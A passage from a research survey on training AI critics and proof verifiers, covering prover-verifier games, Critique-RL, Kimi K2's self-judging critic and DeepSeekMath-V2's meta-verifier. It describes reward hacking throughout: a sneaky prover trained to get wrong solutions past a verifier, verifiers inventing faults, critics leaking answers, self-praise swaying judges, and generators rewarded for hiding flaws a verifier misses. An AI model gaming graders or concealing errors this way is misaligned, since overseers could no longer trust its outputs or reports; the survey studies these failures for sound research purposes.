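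The game has a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The prover solves grade-school math problems in one of two roles, set by its prompt. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier will accept, and in the sneaky role it tries to get wrong ones accepted. A program compares each final answer with the known one, so no person has to label anything. Ideally the verifier would accept every solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and reject every wrong solution from the sneaky one (soundness). The researchers aimed for approximate versions of both.

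Each round begins by training the verifier to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier. For a batch of solutions to one problem, let $V'(z)$ be the verifier's score for solution $z$ minus the batch average. The prover's reward is

$$R(z) = \begin{cases} s \cdot V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z) > 0, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

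where $s$ is $+1$ if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and $-1$ if it does not. A helpful solution that scores 1.5 above average therefore earns 1.5 if it is correct and loses 1.5 if it is wrong. Any solution scoring at or below average loses 1, whatever its answer. In the next round both models restart from their original weights, but the verifier's training data now includes the latest sneaky solutions.

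The verifiers became harder to fool with each round. When the researchers trained fresh sneaky provers to attack them, the attacks needed longer and longer training to succeed. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack of up to 8,000 training steps. However, training was unstable and produced weak provers when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because a sneaky prover of the same size can predict its mistakes.

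The researchers measured legibility by giving contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was rewarded only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check over successive rounds. They ended up about as legible as the original model's and were correct more often. The contractors also grew worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which suggests that errors that fool a small model also fool people in a hurry. That result comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed.

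Training the helpful prover to write legible solutions made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, against 80% for a prover trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Following a suggestion by Kirchner and colleagues, Kim and Lee had one model solve the problem and trained another to rewrite the solution so that it was easy to check. With small open models, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the rewritten solutions were right on 56.9%, while a single prover trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. Using separate models may not explain the whole difference, because the single prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee found the rewritten solutions shorter and better structured, but did not test whether people could check them more easily.

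Both games depend on answer keys and have been tried only on grade-school problems. The sneaky prover may be their more useful product for training critics. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using it to plant errors, since it writes mistakes that are in a model's own style and exploit a verifier's weak points.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

CriticGPT's planted bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones and more severe on average. Some of the difference in difficulty comes from how OpenAI collected the natural bugs, since a contractor had already caught each one in the comparison. The mismatch still affected what the critic learned. Before the search over candidate critiques, CriticGPT had a bigger advantage over ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its reports on natural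 bugs could even be less complete than ChatGPT's, partly because ChatGPT had trained for longer. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had similar training, CriticGPT found more of the natural problems and made fewer false claims.

McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. This was difficult for small models, so the planted bugs had no simple signature. A harder test used competition programs that ChatGPT had written, with a test suite to show which ones worked. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair in which one passed and one failed. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them. The errors were natural but unusually difficult, because the researchers had sampled many programs per problem to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart.

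Planted errors can closely match natural ones when the task is narrow. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) examined 100 of a model's failed multiplication attempts. For each one, a program generated 10,000 artificial errors at the step where the model went wrong, and these included nearly all of the model's real errors. The program produced many of those errors frequently, so the model had probably seen them in training. Training on planted errors still failed to teach models to correct themselves. Self-correction is a different skill from judging someone else's work, but the result suggests that realistic errors may not be enough to train a critic either.

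Proofs are a better test of transfer because their errors are so varied. In one small independent experiment, GPT-4.1 inserted subtle flaws into proofs from a set of 2,000 taken from ProofWiki, an online collection. Reinforcement learning then trained OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to state, from 0 to 100%, how confident it was that a proof was correct. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the stated confidence and the true label. None of the training proofs came from olympiads, but the trained model was tested on grading other models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had already marked out of 42. Its totals differed from the experts' by 5.9 points on average, 46% less than before training. It was also more accurate than o3, a stronger model. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it was still more accurate than before training but less accurate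 than o3.

The same training had little effect on the grading of three weaker open models, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B. On the USA olympiad, Qwen3 30B's error fell by only 1.8%. Yet all three had learned the training task. On held-out proofs with planted flaws, the reward rose by 23% for Qwen3 8B and 17.5% for Qwen3 30B, compared with 13% for o4-mini. A critic's progress on planted errors is therefore poor evidence that it can find natural ones. The experimenter guesses that o4-mini already had habits such as checking its own steps, and that brief training taught it to use them for grading. The open models also had only 55 training steps on a different platform, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model strength.

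Natural errors avoid the mismatch, but someone or something has to label them, as Lean does in *LeanPRM*. For short-answer problems, an answer key can label them, and several projects have used one to train critics on a model's own mistakes.

### Rewarding a critic for better revisions

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains critics to advise a second model, the actor, which is not itself trained. The actor answers a mathematics problem, the critic judges the answer and gives advice, and the actor revises the answer. The paper distinguishes the critic's discriminability, its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from its helpfulness, the value of its advice to the actor.

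The obvious reward for a critic is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Critics trained this way were too conservative, in that they helped keep right answers right but did little to fix wrong ones. Xi and colleagues then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right and 0 otherwise. Critics trained on this reward were too aggressive and led the actor to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

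Either reward can favour a critic that gives the same verdict on every answer, and neither directly penalises a wrong verdict. Suppose the actor is right 66% of the time without help, roughly the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter actor on grade-school problems. Suppose also that demanding changes to every answer fixes a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones and breaks a fraction $b$ of the right ones. Under the first reward, this earns more than approving every answer only if $0.34f > 0.66b$, so the critic must fix wrong answers at almost twice the rate at which it breaks right ones. Under the second, the condition is $0.34f > 0.2 \times 0.66b$, so the rate of fixing need only be about 0.4 times the rate of breaking. In the experiments, critics got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

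Critique-RL's first stage therefore trains judgement alone. The critic earns

$$r_{\text{dis}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its verdict on the original answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second stage adds the reward for a correct revision, $r_{\text{refine}}$, and keeps the first reward at a lower weight:

$$r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{dis}},$$

less a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic. The results below are for 3-billion-parameter models on MATH. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the outcome of the revision.

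| Critic | Actor's accuracy after revising (%) | Critic's verdicts that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| CTRL | 46.1 | 69.3 |
| Critique-RL, first stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Critique-RL, second stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 |
| Both stages, judgement unprotected in the second | 47.3 | 77.7 |
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 |

Rewarding verdicts greatly improved the critic's judgement but had a smaller effect on the actor. The full method beat CTRL by 13.5 points on verdicts but only 2.5 on revised answers, and the first stage alone produced a much better judge than CTRL but no better revisions. A verdict can correctly identify a wrong answer without showing how to fix it. The trained critics also helped on two datasets outside their training, though on TheoremQA, the harder one, the 3-billion-parameter actor improved only from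 15.1% to 16.8%.

### Critics that supply the answer

A critic rewarded for the actor's revisions can also earn that reward by solving the problem itself and telling the actor what to write. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, observed this with Caddie, a method that rewards a critic only for the actor's eventual success. On step-by-step mathematics, the critic began to supply more and more solutions for the actor to follow after a few hundred training steps.

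The training method encourages critics to write out the full solution. Suppose a critic writes four critiques of one attempt, and the actor tries several times with each. Two hints lead to success 60% of the time, a bad hint 20% of the time, and a complete correct solution every time. The average reward is 0.6, so GRPO-style training gives the full solution an advantage of about +1.4 and the two useful hints an advantage of zero. No hint can earn more than a correct solution that the actor always copies. A critic that learns to write solutions has become a generator, and its rewards no longer measure whether it can find faults in someone else's work. Critique-RL's reward formula doesn't rule this out, because a critique with a correct verdict and a complete solution would earn the full reward.

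Polezhaev and colleagues recommend the method for tasks where the critic can't know the answer in advance, such as those that require searching for evidence. On questions that combine facts from several documents, a 4-billion-parameter critic raised the success rate of an actor of the same size from 21.6% to 46.9%. With Kimi K3, a much larger model the critic had never trained with, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 51.0%. The gain with Kimi K3 suggests that the advice is useful to more than one actor, but it doesn't measure how well the critic judges correctness.

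Open-ended writing has no answer key, so the quality of a revision is uncertain. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, also note that a better revision doesn't show that the critique helped. On a writing benchmark where first drafts scored 72.3, an 8-billion-parameter actor gained 0.97 points by revising with no critique. It gained 0.55 with a critique written for a different text, and 2.78 with their trained critic's critique of its own draft. A reward based only on the revision would have credited the critic with improvements that the actor makes anyway.

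These critics are rewarded by a larger judge model that reads the task, draft, critique and revision together. It assesses whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the actor followed the advice and whether the targeted aspect improved. Critics trained on this reward produced larger gains than critics rewarded only for better revisions (2.11 points) or only for plausible critiques (1.90). The judge has no ground truth to check against. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts, but two models can share a mistake. Human readers provide more independent support, though on a small sample. They compared texts from actors trained on revisions guided by different critics. On 50 prompts, they preferred the text from the trained critic's actor 35 times and the text from a much larger untrained critic's actor 7 times.

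## How Kimi K2 used checkable tasks to train a judge of subjective ones

Kim and colleagues' judge of writing had no ground truth to check against, because a short story has no correct answer. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on its open language model of the same name, describes a critic that ranks stories and open-ended answers while it continues to learn from tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and code. Moonshot hopes that training on these tasks also makes the critic better at judging subjective work.

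Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. During reinforcement learning, answer keys and unit tests supply the reward for mathematics, logic puzzles and programming. Moonshot kept only moderately difficult problems for these tasks. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the reward comes from K2's comparisons of its own responses.

### How the critic ranks and how it learns

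Moonshot first trained K2 as a judge before reinforcement learning began, using a mix of public and in-house preference data. K2 then acts as both the actor, which writes several responses to a prompt, and the critic, which compares them in pairs and ranks them.

The critic uses three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and objectivity without flattery. The prescriptive rubrics prohibit a response from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and from explaining why it is a good response. Moonshot added these prohibitions to prevent reward hacking, presumably because self-praise in a response can sway a judge. A separate check in K2's training catches responses that falsely claim to have followed instructions about things like length or style. Moonshot's data team wrote the third set of rubrics for particular kinds of request.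 Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its own sense of what is good, so it does not rank responses simply by adding up rubric scores.

The actor learns from these rankings in the same way as it learns from a unit test. For a prompt $x$, let $r(x, y_i)$ be the reward for response $y_i$ and $\bar{r}(x)$ the average reward in its group. Training lowers the average of

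$$\left(r(x, y_i) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ give the response's probability before and after the update, and $\tau$ limits how far the model moves. For a single response the expression reaches zero when its probability has changed by a factor of $e^{(r - \bar{r})/\tau}$, so responses with above-average rewards become more likely. As in GRPO, nothing in the formula depends on whether the reward was deserved, so the actor also learns from the critic's mistakes.

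Unlike the reward model in ordinary RLHF, which stays fixed while the generator trains, K2's critic is continuously updated on the actor's latest attempts at checkable tasks. Moonshot describes this as transfer learning that grounds the critic's subjective judgements in verifiable data. The description of the method omits the update formula and the form of the critic's training examples, so the following is only one plausible version.

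Suppose K2 has to count the three-digit multiples of 7. One attempt finds 142 multiples up to 999, subtracts the 14 below 100 and gets 128, which matches the answer key. Another misses 98, subtracts only 13 and gets 129. If the critic ranks the second attempt higher, perhaps because its layout is neater, the training update makes that ranking less likely. Later the same critic compares two short stories about a lighthouse keeper's last night on the job. In one, the keeper recalls the day a machine took over the lamp, then climbs the stairs to light it by hand. The other is consistent but dull. A critic that has learned to check each line of a calculation against earlier lines may be more likely to notice the contradiction. But counting multiples of 7 doesn't train it to decide whether the contradiction is a worse fault than the dullness, which is a matter of taste.

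### What would have to carry over

The claim behind this design is that skill at judging checkable work carries over to judging work that nobody can check. To make it precise, take two critics with the same starting model, preference data and rubrics, and update only one of them on checkable tasks. Let $A$ be the share of subjective comparisons in which a critic agrees with careful human readers. Then

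$$\text{transfer} = A(\text{with checkable updates}) - A(\text{without them}).$$

If the updates raise agreement from 70% to 74%, the transfer is four percentage points. The transfer could also be zero or negative even if the model writes excellent stories, because that skill may come from the preference data, the rubrics or its original training on text.

This is a bigger jump than the one Sun and colleagues tested, from easier to harder mathematics, where the standard of correctness stayed the same. There are still reasons to expect some transfer. Much of judging is reading closely, keeping track of what the prompt requires and not being impressed by length or polish, and training on checkable tasks penalises a critic that does these badly. Many open-ended answers also contain facts and inferences that are right or wrong. Moonshot's further reason is that the updates adjust the critic's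 standards as the actor improves. Song and colleagues found that a fixed verifier tends to lose its advantage over an improving generator, so fresh training examples should help, at least on the checkable tasks themselves.

However, a critic trained on mathematics, where problems have one right answer, might treat a disputed question as if it had one too. Canavan and colleagues found something similar in the probes they studied, which were about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics.

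K2's rubrics may add to this problem. Moonshot acknowledges that they can favour responses that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous. The rubrics discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single decisive recommendation when a user asks for one, so K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. The checkable tasks can correct this only for questions with an answer key, such as one about multiples of 7, and not for questions such as whether to leave a job to care for a parent.

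### What the Kimi reports measured

In its description of the critic, *Kimi K2* reports no experiment that isolates the transfer. Its evidence for skill at open-ended tasks comes from comparing the finished model with competitors. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses, K2 had a win rate of 85.0%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 72.8% and Claude Opus 4 at 68.5%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, K2 scored 54.5%, below Claude Opus 4's 59.7%. On Moonshot's own collection of Chinese user queries, K2 beat a version of GPT-4o 65% of the time and lost 17% of the time.

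Human votes are better evidence, because a judging model could share the biases of K2's critic. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a site where people compare anonymous responses, based on more than 3,000 votes. But the ranked models differ in size, data, developer and much else, so the rankings can't isolate the effect of the checkable updates.

Moonshot kept the general approach. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes generative reward models, which are language models that write an evaluation. They grade coding, search and image-related work as well as conversation, assessing qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot uses them in addition to verified rewards. In describing these reward models, the paper does not compare versions trained with and without checkable tasks.

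The same report does test a different kind of transfer. Moonshot trained K2.5 by reinforcement learning on visual tasks with checkable results, such as counting objects and reading charts, and tested it on text-only questions before and after. Its score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. So training on one kind of checkable task can improve a model on another. However, the test measured how well the model answers questions, not how well it judges answers, and the text questions also had right answers.

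### RLLM on three kinds of task

In the second part of their paper, Aggarwal and colleagues applied RLLM, the two-stage procedure described earlier, to three kinds of task. Easy-to-verify problems have final answers that the matching program math-verify can check. Hard-to-verify problems have answers that it can't, such as complicated expressions. Unverifiable tasks are ordinary chat requests with no correct answer.

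For the two kinds of mathematics problem, they trained the same small generator, Qwen3-1.7B, with and without reference answers. The scores are again averages over five mathematics competitions, on which the generator averaged 35.2 before training.

| Training problems | Source of the reward | Reference answers used? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | math-verify | Yes | 39.6 |
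| Easy to verify | Trained 32B judge | Yes | 40.9 |
| Easy to verify | Trained 32B judge | No | 41.2 |
| Hard to verify | math-verify | Yes | 35.7 |
| Hard to verify | Trained 32B judge | Yes | 43.2 |
| Hard to verify | Trained 32B judge | No | 43.4 |

Training on the hard-to-verify problems achieved almost nothing with math-verify as the reward, but with the judge, those problems were more useful than the easy-to-verify ones. Reference answers made the trained judge about 10 points more accurate on held-out responses but did not improve the generator. The judge may not need to be right about every response, as long as it usually ranks better ones above worse ones.

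The generator trained only on mathematics problems, but it was also tested on a physics benchmark to see whether the benefits carried over to another subject. Its physics score rose from 15.6 to 18.8 with the trained judge as its reward, and to 16.5 with the same judge before training, so training the judge seems to have added about two points. But some of the judge's training problems came from a collection that covers physics as well as mathematics, and an untrained judge of only 1.7 billion parameters produced a score of 17.8, higher than the untrained 32-billion-parameter judge did. The results are probably too noisy to conclude much about transfer between subjects. The physics questions also had reference answers, so the results can't show what happens on subjective tasks.

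For the unverifiable tasks, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Here Qwen3-1.7B was both generator and judge, and it had no training as a judge. It read two of its own responses at a time and gave each a score from 0 to 10. If $s_i(i, j)$ is the score for response $i$ when it appears before response $j$, and $s_i(j, i)$ its score when it appears after, the reward for response $i$ in a group of $n$ is

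$$r_i = \frac{1}{2(n-1)} \sum_{j \neq i} \big[s_i(i, j) + s_i(j, i)\big].$$

Eight responses make 28 pairs. Each pair is shown in both orders, which reduces the effect of any tendency to favour whichever response comes first. This gives 56 comparisons, and each response's reward is an average over the 14 that include it. For the win rates below, GPT-4o picked the better response on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and GPT-4.1 did so on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

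| What rewarded the generator | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Athene, an RLHF-style reward model | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Skywork, an RLHF-style reward model | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Itself, judging one response at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Itself, judging pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Itself, judging groups of three | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

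Judging responses in pairs beat judging them one at a time on all three tests, which supports Moonshot's decision to have K2's critic compare responses. The results also show that a small model can improve its writing, as judged by GPT-4.1, by ranking its own attempts.

Aggarwal and colleagues don't measure whether training a judge on checkable tasks improves its grading of subjective ones, which K2's design depends on. They trained a judge on mathematics but graded the chat responses with one that lacked this training. They expect that training the judge would help on unverifiable tasks too, but leave this to future work. The missing comparison looks fairly easy to run. The 32-billion-parameter judge could rank the same chat responses before and after its training on mathematics, and people could say which ranking they agreed with.

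Other results in the paper suggest that a judge's improvement on mathematics may not transfer to stories. When the judge trained on a Llama model's responses instead of the generator's own, it became more accurate on held-out Llama responses, but the generator it then rewarded scored 41.1, compared with 41.9 with an untrained judge. That loss is small enough to be noise. Still, the judge's improvement failed to transfer from one model's mathematics to another's, which should be easier than transferring from mathematics to stories.

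The kind of checkable task also matters, at least for generators. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of questions that covered the same topics but required different forms of answer. The model scored 34.7 on SuperGPQA, which is also a multiple-choice test, after training on multiple-choice questions, and 45.5 after training on problems that required a full mathematical expression. They suspect that multiple-choice training reinforces the shortcut of working backwards from the options. A critic could also learn shortcuts from its checkable tasks and then apply them to subjective ones.

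Canavan and colleagues measured how well their probes transferred to very different tasks, and the results were mixed. These probes are much simpler than a critic that reasons in writing, so we can't tell from the study how well K2's critic would transfer.

### What OpenAI said about tasks that are hard to verify

In July 2025, the month of the K2 report, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean, and many people took this as a sign that OpenAI had found a general way to reward work that no program can check.

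The project's three main researchers, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, discussed it in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. (Alex Wei is not the Jason Wei of the "verifier's law".) Wei said the early sign of success had been progress on hard-to-verify tasks, whereas much of the earlier work in reinforcement learning had concentrated on verifiable rewards. Brown said the techniques for long reasoning, hard-to-verify tasks and running many attempts in parallel were all general-purpose, and that OpenAI had used them in other systems or planned to. The team chose ordinary language over Lean because, in Wei's view, people can reason informally about far more of the world than they can formalise.

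These statements cover what the method achieved and how widely it applies. Wei described the early progress without saying what had supplied the reward in place of an answer key. Three former Olympiad medallists, rather than a learned verifier, graded each of the final proofs and agreed unanimously that they were correct. When the interviewer asked whether the result meant informal verification at scale could match or surpass formal verification, Brown replied that he wouldn't draw that conclusion.

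The phrase "universal verifier" became public in August 2025, when The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had been developing a system of that name, in which a language model checks and grades another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The interview statements don't establish that this system was connected to the Olympiad model, though it may have been. A general-purpose method could also have a model compare each proof with a reference solution, or train a separate grader for each subject on marks from human experts.

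Even if OpenAI did use one verifier for everything, that wouldn't show that skill had carried over from checkable tasks to subjective ones. Developers could train a single model on answer keys for mathematics, expert marks for proofs and human preferences for stories, and the mathematics training might not improve its judgement of stories. The K2 report claims more specifically that checkable tasks were the source of the improvement in subjective judgement.

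### A model that judges its own work

K2's critic and actor are the same model, so the critic may favour its own work, a problem called self-preference. Epoch AI, a research group, found an example when it gave six models tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

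A simple formula helps to show how this might affect K2. Suppose the critic's score for a piece of writing is

$$\text{score} = q + b\,s,$$

where $q$ is its quality, $s$ is how closely it resembles the critic's own style, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is the strength of the bias. With $b = 2$, a human essay of quality 8 and similarity 0 scores 8, while a model's essay of quality 7 and similarity 1 scores 9 and wins. K2's critic doesn't make that comparison during training, because every candidate comes from K2. If all of them have the same similarity, the bias cancels out and the better response wins.

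Some of a model's responses will be more typical of it than others. For example, a draft with quality 7.5 and similarity 0.6 would score 8.7, while a more typical draft with quality 7 and similarity 0.9 would score 8.8. The actor then learns to write more like the second. Over many updates, K2's writing could become more uniform without getting better, even as the critic's scores rose.

Self-judging can still be useful. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-1.7B improved at both mathematics and chat when it graded its own responses. Checkable tasks can also correct some of the bias. When K2's critic prefers a typical but wrong calculation to an unusual correct one, the answer key corrects it. For stories, the outside influences on the critic are the preference data from before reinforcement learning and the human-written rubrics. *Kimi K2.5* uses several alternative rubrics for different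 contexts, so that the generator can't train against a single set of preferences. This makes the wording of any one rubric harder to exploit, but if the same model applies them all, it may favor its own style under each.

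## How DeepSeekMath-V2 trained a proof verifier and a model to check it

Moonshot left out most of the detail of how Kimi K2's critic learns from checkable tasks. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, gave a fuller account of how it trained a model for the narrower task of judging proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. That model, DeepSeekMath-V2, both writes and grades proofs. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted at its release in November 2025 that anyone could download its 685 billion parameters under a permissive licence. Several later projects build on the method.

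Shao and colleagues observe that mathematicians can find faults in a proof without a reference solution, as they must when a problem is still open. They also assume that a proof is more likely to be valid if extensive checking finds no faults, and much of the method depends on this assumption.

### Expert scores as the starting point

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. It had no special training in theorem proving and tended to write short, error-prone arguments, so the researchers had it revise each proof over several rounds.

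Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap got 0. A result cited from a paper did not count unless the proof also proved it. Shao and colleagues don't say how many proofs the experts scored, so it is hard to tell how much expert labour the method needs.

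The verifier reads a problem, a proof and the scoring rules, writes an analysis of any faults, and then scores the proof. DeepSeekMath-V2 trained it with GRPO, using the reward described earlier, which decreases as the verifier's score moves away from the experts' score. A response in the wrong format receives no reward.

### The loophole and the meta-verifier

This reward depends only on the format and the score. Suppose a proof that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$ checks only the cases from 1 to 10. The experts give it 0. The verifier also gives it 0, but because it claims that the proof divides by $n$ and so fails when $n = 0$. The proof never divides by anything. The verifier still earns the full reward, and training reinforces the invented fault along with the correct score.

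To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues asked experts to grade the verifier's analyses as well. An analysis got 0 if all the faults it reported were unfounded and 0.5 if only some were. It also got 0.5 if the faults were real but it described the proof inaccurately or gave a score that didn't match them. Otherwise it got 1. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and added its output to the verifier's reward:

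$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(1 - |\hat{s} - s|\big) \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the verifier's score, $s$ is the experts' score and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. Because the terms are multiplied, the verifier in the example now receives a reward of zero.

The meta-verifier judges only the faults that an analysis reports. Its instructions require it to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. A verifier that overlooks an error usually gives too high a score, which the term $1 - |\hat{s} - s|$ already penalises, but this term can only be computed with a correct label. Where no label exists, meta-verification can catch invented faults but not missed ones.

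On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier rated the analyses, and the verifier had been trained to raise those ratings, so some of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's biases rather than better analysis. The verifier probably didn't raise its ratings by simply no longer reporting faults, because it would then have given flawed proofs too high a score.

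Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same idea in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained two versions of a 35-billion-parameter model to judge proofs from university courses and doctoral exams, using expert notes on every error in each proof. They rewarded one version only for its verdict and the other also for the quality of its explanation. The figures below come from 94 held-out proofs.

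| Training | Wrong proofs rejected | Correct proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 76.1% |
| Reward for the verdict | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| Reward for the verdict and explanation | 72.1% | 66.1% |

Rewarding the explanation also made the verdicts five points more accurate, though there were so few proofs that this gain amounts to only a handful of them. DeepSeek saw no such gain. The difference may be that Kong's team gave their meta-verifier the expert notes, so it could penalise missed errors as well as invented ones.

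The same work suggests that the loophole is a practical problem. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs in the full benchmark, but only 55.1% with a sound explanation. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete reason.

### Rewarding the generator for admitting faults

With the verifier trained, its score could serve as the reward for a generator. Shao and colleagues then ran into a problem with self-assessment. When they asked the generator to write a proof and judge it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the task. The generator writes a proof, then an analysis in the verifier's format, then a score for its own work. Its reward is

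$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \Big(0.76\, s + 0.24\, \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\, m\Big),$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's score for it, and $m$ is the meta-verification grade for the self-assessment. The rewards below assume a correctly formatted response and a self-assessment that passes meta-verification, so that $m = 1$.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
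|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A worthless proof earns a reward of 0 if the generator claims it is perfect and 0.24 if the generator admits it is worthless. A perfect proof that the generator rates as perfect earns 1. The weights still favour correct mathematics over accurate self-assessment, so the generator earns more for a half-right proof that it claims is perfect than for a worthless proof that it admits is worthless. Its best strategy is to find and fix the faults before submitting, as Shao and colleagues intended.

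The formula also determines when an unsure generator should admit failure. Suppose the verifier will give its proof a score of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Claiming success adds $0.24p$ to the expected reward and admitting failure adds $0.24(1-p)$, so admitting failure gives the higher expected reward when $p$ is below one half. Meta-verification slightly favours claiming success, because an admission has to name real faults, while a claim of perfection names none and passes almost automatically. If admissions receive an average meta-verification grade of 0.8, the threshold falls to about 0.44.

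A self-assessment counts as "honest" here if it agrees with the verifier. If the generator detects a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, it earns 0.76 for reporting the flaw and scoring itself 0, but 1 for omitting the flaw and giving itself a perfect score. The generator's instructions include the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized", but this is true only of flaws the verifier can detect.

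### How the model took over the labelling

As the generator improved, its proofs began to contain errors that the verifier often missed in a single attempt. Such proofs make the best training examples for the verifier, but they are also the slowest for people to grade. DeepSeek at first helped its experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses for each proof. It then automated the whole process:

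1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs $m$ meta-verifications, where $m$ is now a number of checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof receives that score as its label. If no reported fault in any analysis survives, the label is 1. In all other cases DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

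Suppose $k$ is 2 and a proof gets eight analyses. Six find nothing wrong, one gives 0.5 for a missing case, and one gives 0 for a supposed contradiction. If the meta-verifications confirm the missing case but not the contradiction, the proof has a real fault but no valid analysis at the lowest score, so it gets no automatic label. If two analyses instead give 0 for the same contradiction and the meta-verifications confirm both, the label is 0.

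This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, so the generation–verification gap also applies to checking proofs. Training on these labels then teaches the verifier to find in one attempt faults that previously took many. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they don't give the rate of agreement or the values of $n$, $m$ and $k$.

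In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first, started the generator from its weights, and then combined both skills in one model before the next round. The final model writes proofs, checks them and reviews those checks. This avoids much duplicated training, but all three roles probably share some weaknesses as a result.

### Searching with 64 proofs and 64 checks

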